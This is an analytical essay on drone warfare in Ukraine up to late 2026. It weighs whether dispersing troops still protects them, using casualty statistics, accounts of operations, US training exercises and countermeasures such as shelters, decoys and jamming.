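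Vitalii Hersak, whose drone battalion supported the assaults, did not call this a counteroffensive, because the Russians were not moving back. Some of the land may have been contested ground that Ukraine cleared of infiltrators. That would still be a gain, but clearing infiltrators is easier than breaking a firm defence.

His battalion's method was to attack the defenders' shelters before sending in infantry. Heavy drones dropped spiked bombs that pierce a roof and then set off ten kilograms of explosive inside. Other drones scouted, carried out strikes and watched over the assault teams. Horowitz and colleagues add that Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and bring up supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones are least able to spot them.

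The same month, Russian troops lost access to Starlink, which they had used to coordinate units and control drones. Urubkov called this the most significant event of early 2026. Ukrainian commanders told the Kyiv Independent that the cutoff came at just the right time for their attacks in the south.

Horowitz and colleagues instead treat the growth of Ukraine's drone force as the most important factor. Its strikes on radars, jamming stations, command posts and supply routes left the defending Russian units with less information and forced them to disperse. In this case, dispersion made them less able to respond.

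Both explanations can be true, since losing Starlink and losing command posts each slow the Russian response to an attack. Their separate effects are hard to estimate because both losses happened at about the same time. Ukraine kept gaining ground through the spring, so the Starlink cut was either a lasting handicap or one of several causes.

### Operation Vivaldi and the autumn

A longer Ukrainian operation north of Lyman, Operation Vivaldi, is better evidence about the method. The 3rd Corps launched it in May and freed up to 250 square kilometres, according to *An Overture to Victory* (Rose 2026). The French analyst Clément Molin estimated the gain at more than 200 square kilometres in about four months, according to shelter.in.ua. That averages about two square kilometres a day, although most of the ground changed hands in a few weeks near the end.

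The corps first targeted supply, using two extra drone brigades to attack river crossings and roads far behind the Russian front. Russian drone crews ran short of people, parts and power. The corps says it also killed experienced operators of Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, and that Russia then withdrew the unit from the area. Without its drones, the Russian force could no longer watch the gaps in its own thin line.

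Small Ukrainian groups then advanced from three sides, mainly by infiltration, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). Some soldiers worked in pairs even when clearing houses. In *Survival is 'just a bonus'*, Terajima (2026) describes one such reconnaissance team in an abandoned village. Drones had surrounded a house there, but soldiers still had to deal with the Russian who walked out.

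Rose sees Vivaldi as a model for a much larger breakthrough. In *Как украинцам удалось сдвинуть фронт с мертвой точки* (2026), a column for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, the analyst Mykola Beleskov similarly argued that the technologies behind the deadlock could also end it. Meduza is more sceptical. It found no sign of manoeuvre warfare, in which fast-moving forces pass through a gap and attack deep in the enemy's rear, and considered the depth of the advance typical for this stage of the war. Ukrainian soldiers credit a new tactic but are keeping the details secret, so outsiders cannot yet tell which view is right.

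The distances support Meduza's view. An advance of 10 to 15 kilometres is shorter than the depth Lasiichuk estimates for the kill zone on one side of the front. Troops who advance that far are still within reach of drones from further back, and their supplies have to cross a longer stretch of dangerous ground. To continue, they would have to suppress the next set of drone crews as well.

The advantage in drones can also change hands quickly. Kirichenko judged in December 2025 that Russia was winning the drone war. Seven months later, Kofman, Massicot and Evans credited Ukraine's drones with changing the war's momentum (*How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, 2026).

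By late November 2026 movement had slowed on both sides. Revishvili (2026), in *Collapse of Russia's Strategic Objectives*, reports that Maxim Zhorin, a deputy commander of the Ukrainian forces in the area, said Vivaldi had formally ended. Zhorin gave the example of units that lose 1.9 square kilometres in a week and retake 1.7. The newsletter Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, counted an average of 147 ground engagements a day in the last week of November, down from 179 the week before, and considered it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas was over.

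The same newsletter recorded no Ukrainian gains that week, yet Russia's holdings in the Donbas shrank by about seven square kilometres, presumably because the land became contested. Russia gained ground elsewhere, including 14 square kilometres north and north-east of Kharkiv. Vivdych (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*, that Russian soldiers near Lyman were still trying to infiltrate in groups of two to four. Frozen ground makes it easier for vehicles to leave the roads, and the Institute for the Study of War expected a winter push.

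### Can a thin line hold?

Military planners long believed that a defence needs a minimum number of troops per kilometre of front. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) tested this belief when NATO was about to cut its forces in Europe. Most estimates of the minimum were near one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres, or 500 to 600 soldiers per kilometre, assuming 15,000 soldiers in a division. Supporters of the idea expected a defence below the minimum to suffer deep breakthroughs and encirclements, even if the attacker's forces were spread just as thinly.

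Biddle and colleagues concluded that no such fixed minimum exists. Thinner forces tend to favour the attacker, but the effect need not be decisive and depends on the size of the attacking army and on both sides' weapons and methods. They expected a very thin defence to work if the defender adapted its methods and the attacker's forces also shrank.

They wrote equations linking density to the outcome of a campaign, then tested them with controlled experiments in JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The equations also included the pace of the attack, the depth of the defence, reserves, weapons and terrain. Drones like those in Ukraine did not exist at the time, so the study is better evidence against a universal minimum density than for any particular density today.

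The first year of the war in Ukraine fits their conclusion. In June 2022 the Dupuy Institute estimated that there were 121 soldiers per kilometre, far below the supposed minimum, and Christopher Lawrence wondered why the lines were not more fluid. He did not know, but suggested that each side might be spotting any concentration of troops and responding with fire or reserves. Three months later, Ukraine's surprise offensive near Kharkiv succeeded, which suggests that a thin line was safe only while the defender could see a large attack coming.

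Drones have since made a large attack much easier to see and harder to carry out. They have in effect created the condition that Biddle and colleagues attached to thin defences, because even an attacker with a big army can bring only a few men at a time to the point of attack. Infiltrators do get through, but a gap in the line is less dangerous than it used to be, because the tanks and supply trucks that once followed the infantry through it would now have to cross the kill zone.

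Such a defence depends more on drone crews than on infantry. An officer of Ukraine's 225th Assault Regiment told the Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults increase whenever his drone teams come under fire and have to move or make repairs. Infiltrators who get far enough can attack the crews, which opens more gaps. Operation Vivaldi did the same to a Russian defence on a larger scale.

The quality of the troops matters too. When the 225th arrived at Huliaipole in November 2025, the defence was close to collapse. One of its battalion commanders blamed the local Territorial Defence brigades, which he said did not have enough people or prepared positions and fled or hid at first contact. The Kyiv Independent also describes those brigades as poorly equipped and poorly motivated, though the commander had reason to make his own regiment look good. Russia captured the town the following January.

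A thin defence can rely less on its reserves than it could in 1991. HERO's rule, like German practice in 1917, depended on troops further back who could reach a threatened sector within hours. In a deep kill zone, those troops might need a day or more to walk there, or might lose their vehicles on the way. A thin defence may therefore handle a few infiltrators well but struggle against many arriving together in fog.

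### Drones or a shortage of men?

Ukraine's line would probably be thicker if the army had more infantry. Axe reports that the army's roughly 130 ground combat brigades were short of about 100,000 trained infantry in August 2025, perhaps half of what they needed. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a research group that summarised Lee and Kofman's findings, called the shortage a key factor in why the front was thin. Small Russian groups could move miles behind the line partly because there were no troops there to stop them.

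The timing does not show how much of the thinning came from drones and how much from the shortage of soldiers. Kashaba remembers the shortage becoming noticeable in February 2024, only a month after the Russians began hunting infantry with FPV drones at Chasiv Yar. The two causes also affect each other, since an army short of infantry relies more on drones, and a soldier who cannot be relieved stays at the front until he is exhausted.

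Horowitz and colleagues write that Ukraine cannot match Russia's manpower, yet Russian soldiers also hide in small dugouts and attack in twos and threes. A lack of men therefore cannot be the main reason for such small groups. The comparison is only partial, because there is no published count of Russian infantry per kilometre in similar sectors to compare with the Ukrainian figure of six.

Two of the long stays at the front had different causes. Drones trapped Kenya, whose commanders had a replacement ready but could not get the replacement to the foxhole. Oleksiy, an infantry officer in the Zaporizhzhia region, spent 343 days at the front and had a chance to leave, Tarasova-Markina and Kent report. He stayed because his company was short of men and about half of those it had were over 50. He would probably have gone home if someone could have taken his place.

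By a rough calculation, the 100,000 missing infantry would add 143 soldiers per kilometre if spread over the 700 kilometres of active front. With a third of them in position at any time, the thinnest sectors would have 54 infantry per kilometre instead of six. If two soldiers held each post, the gaps between posts would shrink from about 330 metres to less than 40.

Commanders would probably not use all the new soldiers that way. Twenty-seven posts need far more deliveries of food and water than three, and every delivery gives the enemy another chance to find a post. Some soldiers would be more useful as reserves, or as replacements who let others rest. Oleksiy's ideal was a month at the front followed by a month of recovery. More infantry would make that possible only where soldiers can still cross the kill zone to change places.

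## Have dispersed troops been any safer?

Dispersed troops have probably been safer than massed troops would have been, but no published figures prove it. After Russian assault groups shrank to a handful of men in 2025, Russia still lost more than a thousand soldiers a day. By November 2026 it was losing about twice as many. These totals also depend on how many men attack and how many drones the defenders fly, and nobody has published losses by size of group. American training exercises give more direct evidence that extra spacing now protects troops less than it used to.

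### The dispersion paradox

In *The Dispersion Paradox* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that dispersion can now do harm. He cites Ukrainian reports that about 1,200 Russian soldiers were being killed or wounded each day in late December 2025. During that year the Russians had done most of what Western manuals advise. Their assault groups had shrunk from platoons to teams of four to six men. Soldiers prepared hidden holes, moved almost entirely at night in bounds of 200 to 400 metres, and used nets that mask body heat. Ruzic reasons that if more dispersion brought proportionally more protection, losses should have levelled off or fallen once these changes were complete.

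Ruzic blames long exposure and the loss of mutual support. A company that attacks together is easy to see, but the defenders may have only 10 to 20 minutes to detect it, decide what to do and strike. A six-man team creeping through rubble might appear on camera a dozen times in two hours, each time too briefly for a human crew to attack. He argues that software can join these glimpses together, predict its route and send a drone to wait for the team.

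A company can also shoot at drones in volume, share jammers and have one part cover another's movement. Six men 400 metres from the next group can do little of this. Ruzic gives the example of Russian positions near Borova, which Ukrainian forces captured in July 2025 using only aerial drones and ground robots. The isolated defenders surrendered by holding up cardboard signs, and Ukrainian infantry then moved in without a fight.

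Ruzic calls the link between dispersion and high losses "suggestive, not definitive". He has no casualty figures by group size and no comparison of similar attacks at different spacings. He lists other possible causes of the losses: more Ukrainian drones, more aggressive Russian attacks, less foliage to hide in and worse-trained Russian troops. He advises favouring speed over stealth and keeping small groups close enough to help one another. An army that did this would still be dispersed, but less widely than current Western doctrine prefers.

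He writes that Ukrainian forces recorded 25,000 confirmed Russian deaths from drone strikes in October 2025, but that figure probably includes the wounded. At 1,200 killed and wounded a day, with drones causing 70 per cent, drones would have killed or wounded about 26,000 that month. The 25,000 could all be deaths only if nearly everyone hit by a drone died.

### Were the losses unusual?

Losses had already reached 1,200 a day before December 2025. The table uses totals from Ukraine's General Staff. Euromaidan Press compiled the totals for 2022 to 2025, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* reported those for 2026. The daily averages are rounded.

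| Period | Reported Russian losses | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from 24 February | 106,000 | 340 |
| 2023 | 253,000 | 690 |
| 2024 | 430,000 | 1,170 |
| 2025 | 418,000 | 1,150 |
| January–November 2026 | 449,404 | 1,350 |
| November 2026 alone | 68,104 | 2,270 |

Russia was already losing about as many men a day in 2024, before its assault groups had finished shrinking. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, counts about 2.2 million Ukrainian drones of all types in 2024, and Zagorodnyuk gives four million for 2025. Losses stayed level while the number of drones nearly doubled. Smaller groups may have offset some of the effect of the extra drones, but better Russian jamming could also have done so.

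The number of men attacking matters just as much. In an invented example, 2,000 soldiers attack each day in platoons and 60 per cent, or 1,200, become casualties. If smaller groups cut each soldier's risk by a third, to 40 per cent, but the army now sends 3,000 men, it still takes 1,200 casualties a day. The real figures are unknown, so a constant total doesn't show whether dispersion helps, does nothing or does harm.

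The rise in autumn 2026 shows how strongly orders affect total losses. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that Russia stepped up its attacks during peace talks and lost 2,980 men on 8 November, a record for one day. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps, which faces some of the heaviest attacks, told him that Russian officers had to capture places by fixed dates and so could no longer stop failing attacks. Groups of two or three men were common by then, so total losses alone would misleadingly make dispersion look twice as harmful as it had a year earlier.

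Losses do not simply follow the number of attacks either. According to Jomini of the West, Russian ground attacks in the last week of November fell to their lowest daily rate in five reporting periods. Yet the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 28, 2026* (2026) lists 2,825 losses for 27 November, well above the month's average. One day's figure is weak evidence, and a count of attacks doesn't show how many men took part. Drones also hit soldiers who are carrying supplies or waiting behind the front, so the losses include men who took no part in an attack.

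### Can the totals be trusted?

The General Staff belongs to one side in the war, so its totals need an outside check. In November 2026 hackers gave journalists millions of death records from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September, and estimates about 700,000 when deaths not yet registered are included. The journalists compared the records with their own list of named dead, Russia's probate registry and court rulings, and concluded that the data were genuine.

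Other outlets used the same leak to estimate 611,000 and 670,000 deaths, according to Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026). The lower estimate leaves out everyone a court declared dead, and the outlets also modelled late registrations differently.

By the end of September the General Staff had counted about 1.53 million Russians killed and wounded. That total does not look inflated, given 600,000 to 700,000 dead. The leaked records stop in September, so they cannot yet confirm the surge in October and November. The last months they cover are also incomplete, because late registrations have grown sharply since 2024 (Meduza, *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine*, 2026).

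If both counts are roughly right, more than two in five Russian casualties have died. Euromaidan Press gives a much higher share for June 2026, with potentially 26,200 dead out of 39,300 casualties, or two-thirds. It also cites an estimate for 2025 by Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, of about 110,000 dead out of 416,550, or about a quarter. These estimates are too far apart to show a trend.

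A soldier in a remote hole may be less likely to become a casualty but more likely to die if he does, since a wounded man can wait days for evacuation. Spreading out could therefore reduce casualties but increase deaths, so whether it seems to have made soldiers safer could depend on which is counted.

### Is a slow approach worse than a fast one?

Ruzic's point about exposure is sound in principle, because an enemy who searches longer finds more people. Whether this exposure outweighs the other effects of dispersion depends on the enemy's weapons, as a rough calculation shows.

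Suppose a company of 120 men can either cross together in 15 minutes or go forward in twenty teams of six over two hours. The defenders always have a target in view and can make 40 drone attacks an hour, and one attack in four wounds or kills one man. Crossing together, the company would suffer 10 attacks and lose two or three men, while the separate teams would suffer 80 attacks and lose 20 men in total. Under these assumptions, spreading out multiplies losses by eight instead of reducing them.

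Artillery would also threaten the company. If the company covers an area of 200 by 100 metres and each shell has a lethal area of 600 square metres, each shell causes between three and four casualties. Five shells would kill or wound about 18 men, which almost wipes out the company's advantage. The same five shells would probably hit none of the teams if the teams were spread over four square kilometres. Massing therefore helps only against an enemy who has many drones but no artillery, bombs or mines ready to use against massed troops. Ukraine has fewer shells than it would like, but enough to inflict heavy casualties on a company in the open.

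The 15-minute crossing is also optimistic. The kill zone in Lasiichuk's sector is roughly 20 kilometres deep on one side of the line, and a company on foot would need about five hours to walk that far, so massing would save it no time. It could cross quickly only in vehicles or on motorcycles, and the failed assault near Lyman suggests that speed and numbers together are not enough.

Ruzic also gives software a larger role than the evidence from 2025 supports. He reports that Ukraine tested drone swarms in more than 100 operations that year, with 8 to 25 drones in each. A hundred operations with 25 drones each would use 2,500 drones, less than a thousandth of the year's supply, so swarms could have caused hardly any of Russia's losses. Constant observation by human crews could still produce the long exposure he describes, and better software would make that exposure worse.

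Ruzic's point about mutual support holds up better. A jammer protects only the soldiers near it, so twenty separate teams need many more jammers than one company. The danger he describes is greatest when an army spreads its soldiers out faster than it can equip them to defend themselves.

### What share of casualties do drones cause?

Most estimates of drones' share of casualties fall between 70 and just over 80 per cent, but they measure different things. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that 415,000 Russians were killed or gravely injured in 2025, and Forces News' *Drone kills* attributes as many as 80 per cent of casualties to attack drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses* gives the highest figure, for March 2026.

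| Source | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Small Wars Journal | 70% | Russian casualties in late 2025, an estimate |
| Forces News | Up to 80% | Russian casualties from attack drones |
| Molloy | About 80% | Battlefield casualties, an assessment |
| Zagorodnyuk | Over 80% | Enemy casualties credited to Ukrainian drone units |
| Euromaidan Press | Up to 90% | Russian casualties from FPV drones alone, June 2026 |
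| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | 96% | Video-confirmed hits on Russian soldiers, March 2026 |

The 96 per cent figure comes from ePoints, the scheme that rewards units for hits they can prove on video. In March 2026 it recorded 33,988 hits on soldiers by drones and 1,363 by artillery. A drone usually films its own attack, whereas a gun crew needs somebody else to film where the shell lands. The ministry's breakdown also has no entry for mines, glide bombs or rifles. The figure therefore overstates drones' share of casualties by an unknown amount.

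Adding up units' claims does not solve the problem. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, reported striking more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026 and more than 50,000 over the autumn, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The November figure is about 29 per cent of the General Staff's total for that month. Ordinary brigades also have drone crews, so if the branch's claims are accurate, drones as a whole accounted for at least that share.

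Dispersion may still protect troops even when drones cause a high share of casualties. If spacing protected troops perfectly from shells but not at all from drones, drones would cause nearly every casualty even when the total was small. The drone share does not measure how many more soldiers other weapons would have killed if the troops had stood closer together.

### How many drones does one casualty take?

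If Ukraine used four million drones in 2025 and drones caused some 300,000 Russian casualties, it used about 13 drones for each casualty. The 300,000 is a rounded figure based on Britain's estimate of 415,000 casualties. If drones caused 70 per cent of those, or 290,000, the result is about 14 drones for each casualty. If they caused 80 per cent, or 332,000, it is about 12.

Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026 and that Ukraine launched 50 per cent more, or about 450,000. If FPV drones caused 90 per cent of Russia's 39,300 casualties that month, Ukraine again used about 13 drones per casualty.

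The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation for 2025 relies on several doubtful assumptions:

- **Every drone flew that year.** Molloy reports that Ukrainian companies were making FPV drones at a rate of 4.5 million a year by 2025, but that the armed forces used an average of just over 200,000 drones a month. That is about 2.4 million in a year, or eight per casualty.
- **Each drone flew once.** Scouting drones and heavy bombers fly many missions, so a count of drones is not a count of attacks.
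- **Soldiers were the only targets.** In March 2026 Ukraine recorded 151,207 hits on targets of all kinds, and only about 23 per cent were on soldiers. If crews divided their drones in the same proportion, they used about three on soldiers for each casualty. The real number is probably higher, because a man who hides is harder to hit than a parked truck.

Each casualty takes three to 13 drones, and even three is far from one drone for every soldier. Ruzic gives accuracies of 20 to 50 per cent for drones with human pilots and 80 to 90 per cent for autonomous ones. Those rates can be compatible with 13 drones per casualty if they exclude drones that jamming, weather or a broken cable stopped before they reached a target.

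The number of drones needed to attack soldiers doesn't make attacks too expensive, so it doesn't protect them. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, and thirteen at that price cost $4,550. Fibre-optic drones have become much more expensive because the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, so thirteen spools would cost more than $32,000. That may persuade a crew to save its jam-proof drones for vehicles, but it will not stop an army with plenty of cheap radio-controlled drones from attacking soldiers.

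The ratio is weak evidence on whether spacing works, because there is no matching figure for troops in larger groups. A drone that explodes among ten men might wound three, so the same crews might need far fewer drones per casualty against a platoon. That difference would be the ordinary benefit of dispersion, and it could be large without appearing in the data.

Comparing years does not help much either. If drones caused 70 per cent of casualties in both 2024 and 2025, Ukraine used about seven drones per casualty in 2024 and nearly 14 in 2025, which might mean that smaller Russian groups had become harder to hit. But if drones caused only 40 per cent of casualties in 2024, when artillery caused more of them, Ukraine was already using about 13 drones per casualty that year, and the rate barely changed. Good data on the drone share in 2024 would help answer the question more than a better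 count of drones.

### Losses against ground and against the size of the force

Dispersed soldiers might survive but take no ground, so analysts often divide losses by the area gained. In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister claimed 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded, and the monitoring group DeepState measured a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres. These figures, both reported by the Kyiv Independent, work out at about 250 casualties per square kilometre.

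Russia did worse in October, when its forces took 139.85 square kilometres and lost 167.14, according to the Institute for the Study of War's assessment, republished as Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Its 54,400 reported casualties amount to about 390 for each square kilometre taken. A figure per square kilometre of net gain would be meaningless, because Russia lost more ground than it took.

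The rise from 250 to 390 is approximate because the two groups draw their maps differently. The casualty figures also cover the whole front, including places where Russian troops were defending. The figures support the view that small groups of troops struggle to make progress against a defence with many drones. They cannot show whether those troops were too scattered, because a dense attack that failed would produce an even worse ratio.

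Dividing losses by the size of the force allows a comparison with older wars. UNITED24 Media puts the Russian force fighting Ukraine at just over 700,000. Its reported losses in 2025 were about 0.16 per cent of that number a day, or 60 per cent over the year. American ground combat troops lost 53 per cent a year in 1918, and the Soviet army lost 88 per cent a year in the Second World War. If Russian losses continued at the November 2026 rate for twelve months, they would reach about 118 per cent of the force.

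The First World War also combined low daily losses with very high yearly losses. The daily average of 0.16 per cent covers all 700,000 troops, many of whom serve far behind the front, so the men in the assault groups must be losing a much larger share each day. These men are the most dispersed soldiers in the army, and nobody has published a loss rate for them.

### Spreading out further in the Mojave

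Training exercises can provide some of the evidence that the war cannot, because both sides' positions and losses are known. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Black, Fulcher and Ratta described two exercises involving their own regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry. The regiment had always kept its platoons apart mainly to avoid leaving gaps in its defence unwatched. In these exercises it spread them further, accepting weaker security in the hope of better protection.

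The attackers were two brigades with more drones than the regiment usually faces. One was an armoured brigade that had combined its jamming platoon with a new drone platoon in a single reconnaissance company. Its drones forced both of the regiment's mortar platoons to spend the first days avoiding attack instead of supporting the infantry. The other brigade belonged to an Army programme for trying out new equipment and had extra means of reconnaissance and strike.

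The regiment also had a drone force, Centaur Squadron. It used drones to lay minefields on supply routes and attacked the armoured brigade's bridging equipment as the brigade tried to cross an obstacle. It took over the signals of some enemy drones and hunted the operators of others. The officers had previously spoken of a dead zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep behind an attacking brigade's front. They now found a similar zone behind their own front, even though the desert had none of the thick minefields and fortifications that slow movement in Ukraine.

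Combined losses in these two exercises were the highest in more than two and a half years. The officers suspect that commanders on both sides, seeing how much damage their drones had done, sent tanks and infantry forward more often. The regiment's counterattacks worked because the attackers could not bring enough troops through the dead zone to hold the positions they took. As in Ukraine, total losses depended partly on how often commanders chose to attack.

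The officers judged that dispersion, though still useful, had "likely passed its point of maximum utility", partly because drones easily hit vehicles at any spacing. They also found that small units were less likely to escape notice than in earlier wars, because the enemy now had so many sensors. Platoons without anti-aircraft weapons had to rely on camouflage, rifles and shotguns.

The evidence fits the weak version of the claim, but the exercises were not a controlled test of spacing. The regiment spread out while its opponents were acquiring more drones, so losses might have been higher still if the platoons had stayed at their usual distances. The officers do not compare battalions that faced the same brigade at different spacings, and two exercises would be a small sample even if they did.

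Simulation adds its own errors. No bombs explode in an exercise, so rules determine what a drone destroys. Those rules may overstate the effect of drones, which in Ukraine often miss or lose their signal. Soldiers in an exercise also don't spend five months in a hole, bleed while waiting for evacuation or refuse to leave cover because a friend has just died.

A better test at the same place could have two similar battalions defend against the same brigade, one at its usual spacing and the other spread further out, and then swap. Ruzic asks for something close to this. He wants training centres to measure how survival varies with group size during moves that last several hours, and how often a detection leads to an attack. He also wants them to find the greatest distance at which units can still help one another, the limit the regiment seems to have crossed.

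### Evolution or revolution?

The argument about dispersion is part of a wider one about whether drones have changed war itself. Two well-known sceptical judgements date from an earlier stage of the war in Ukraine. Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that tank losses there were no worse than in past major wars. Stacie Pettyjohn found in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that drones had changed the fighting without replacing older weapons.

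Both wrote before Ukraine had millions of drones a year, so their evidence cannot settle the question for 2026. Biddle's measure has also become harder to use. On 27 November 2026 the General Staff reported the loss of three Russian tanks, against 575 trucks and other vehicles and 2,825 people. Tank losses are low because commanders on both sides now keep most of their tanks out of reach, so the loss rate is a poor guide to what would happen to a tank that attacked.

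His broader point, that the war continues older trends, has held up better. Russia lost 60 per cent of its force in 2025, which is within the range of loss rates in the world wars, even though drones caused most of the casualties. A new weapon can transform a soldier's life without causing an unprecedented rate of loss if it mostly kills soldiers whom artillery would once have killed. The figures for November 2026 may indicate a worse rate, but a single month of attacks with heavy casualties is not comparable with a yearly average.

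Zagorodnyuk argues that warfare has undergone a revolution, but he bases this only slightly on loss rates. His test is whether established ways of fighting have stopped producing the results armies expect. Railways and the telegraph don't meet it, because they changed supply and command but left the basic logic of battle intact. In Ukraine, he argues, troops who mass usually suffer losses before they meet any enemy infantry, and control of the upper air no longer protects soldiers from drones flying at treetop height. Drone units make up about a fifth of Ukraine's forces but, he says, cause more than four-fifths of enemy casualties.

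Zagorodnyuk also answers the objection that Ukraine relies on drones only because it lacks aircraft and infantry. He accepts that shortages explain why Ukraine adopted drones so quickly, but points out that Iran's drones have since caused trouble for American and Gulf forces that have no such shortages. As a former Ukrainian defence minister, he has an interest in persuading NATO to learn from Ukraine, but he concedes that people rarely recognise a military revolution while it is happening and that whether this is one will have to be judged later.

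Events since his article appeared in April 2026 give each side some support. Russia's advances stalled that spring, although its assault groups were as small as ever. Rob Lee told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had moved ahead in parts of its drone warfare and had also learned to counter infiltration. Biddle and Zagorodnyuk would both expect such a shift, Biddle because he holds that results depend on how well armies use their weapons, and Zagorodnyuk because he regards fast adaptation as the most important military skill of the new era.

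Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree less about dispersion than their labels suggest. Biddle considers it one of the essential responses to firepower, and Zagorodnyuk treats small, scattered assault groups as a structural consequence of having so many drones overhead. Neither thinks soldiers would be safer bunched together, and neither supports the strong version of the claim that AI-enabled sensing ends the protection of dispersion.

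Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree mainly about whether a scattered army can come together again. Under Biddle's modern system, a skilled army should still be able to concentrate at a chosen place if it first suppresses the enemy's fire. Zagorodnyuk doubts that existing doctrine makes this possible, at least while drones favour the defender. The closest test so far is Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine suppressed the Russian drone crews but never sent a massed force through the gap.

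## What protects troops when spacing is not enough?

Where drones can find and attack individual soldiers, a roof and good concealment often protect them better than spacing. For example, at Maurin's two positions near Kotlyne, a village west of Pokrovsk, the open trench lost its first eight defenders within a day, while six riflemen in two covered holes held out for ten days.

Spacing within the positions does not explain the difference. The eight men in the 80-metre trench could stand ten metres apart, while the three in each hole were close enough for one grenade to hit them all. Besides cover and camouflage, the riflemen had two radios and a drone that brought them water and ammunition. Other drones and artillery harassed the Russians the riflemen had pinned down.

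One such case disproves the claim that drones quickly kill everyone near the front, but it cannot show how often similar holes fail. Maurin calls the contrast "almost caricatural" and says it does not yield a doctrine. Both armies also have far more drones now than they had then.

### Going underground

A deep shelter protects troops because the earth overhead stops fragments and blocks a drone's view. Maurin argues that a trench is now useful mainly as the way into tunnels, dugouts or cellars. A soldier in a Ukrainian drone unit told LRT, the Lithuanian broadcaster, that a trench can be safer than a pick-up truck 20 kilometres from the Russians. Soldiers survived for months in dugouts near Kostiantynivka and Chasiv Yar, which supports this view, but no published loss rates compare covered positions with open ones.

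The entrance is the weak point against drones as well as glide bombs. A drone can fly in or wait outside for someone to come out. Reporters from LRT watched on a screen as Ukrainian FPV drones attacked Russians in a forest belt. One man ran from his burning dugout to hide among the trees, and a drone killed him there.

Life underground is also hard. Soldiers told LRT about frostbite and standing knee-deep in water. Building a shelter takes timber and other materials, which somebody has to bring through the kill zone. Digging helps defenders much more than attackers, who must leave their shelters to gain ground.

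### Camouflage, decoys and bad weather

Camouflage has to work against both ordinary cameras, which record shape, colour and movement, and heat cameras, which pick out anything warmer or colder than its surroundings. Netting that holds back body heat makes a soldier harder to spot at night, but only while he stays behind it. Russian assault teams used such nets in 2025, but nobody has measured how many men the nets saved. Machines are harder to hide. Kostiuk and colleagues report that ground robots' hot engines, motors and batteries stand out on heat cameras, and that the robots' makers cannot afford much thermal camouflage.

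Decoys protect a target by giving the enemy false ones to attack. If a crew sets up three convincing dummies near its gun, an enemy with one drone who cannot tell the real gun from the dummies has a one-in-four chance of choosing it. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian dummies and thermal decoys made Russian drone operators waste time and munitions, but give no figures.

In Kosovo, dummies absorbed guided bombs. A dummy that absorbs one $350 drone is worth using only if it costs very little or the enemy is short of drones. It may still save a real gun by giving its crew time to move.

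Bad weather protects everyone in an area at no cost, though that includes the enemy's troops. Kunertova and Herzog (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, point out that small drones, like other consumer electronics, cope badly with strong wind and heavy rain, and that cold drains their batteries and shortens their range. Bad weather helps more on a journey than during a long stay, because soldiers can wait for fog before they set out but cannot count on it for months at a post.

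### Jamming and the drones that defeat it

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the pilot's commands or the drone's video. Early in the war, jammers filled large trucks, but during 2023 both sides developed versions weighing 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or a small vehicle could carry. Pilots responded by changing frequencies. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, says that drone makers must update their software every four to six weeks to keep ahead of jamming, so a jammer that worked last month may not work today.

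Jamming does not stop fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable. Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to make them in large numbers, and Russia began mass production in November 2024. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September 2026 they made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Russia is still extending the method to other models. In NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's president warned that Russian forces had stepped up their use of cable-controlled Molniya drones in several areas that November.

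Jamming still has some value because it pushes the enemy towards fibre-optic drones, which are less convenient to use. dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains that the spool of cable limits their range and payload. Kostiuk and colleagues add that they are slower and harder to control than radio-controlled drones.

The defences against fibre-optic drones are physical. Ukrainian units have put up rotating barriers of barbed or razor wire to cut the cables. Because the drones give off no radio signal, Ukrainian firms have also built detectors that combine microphones, infrared lights and cameras, with a range of around a kilometre. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a minute, which gives troops enough time to get under a nearby roof but not to cross a field.

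### Attacking the drones and their crews

An army can also protect its soldiers by destroying the drones that look for them. In 2023 Ukrainian units began building fast FPV drones that rammed Russian reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions in the air. Shooting down one reconnaissance drone protects every post it would have watched and deprives artillery and aircraft of targets. Kostiuk and colleagues say that interceptors, camouflage, decoys and frequent moves together reduced the number of successful Russian reconnaissance flights, but they do not estimate how much the interceptors contributed.

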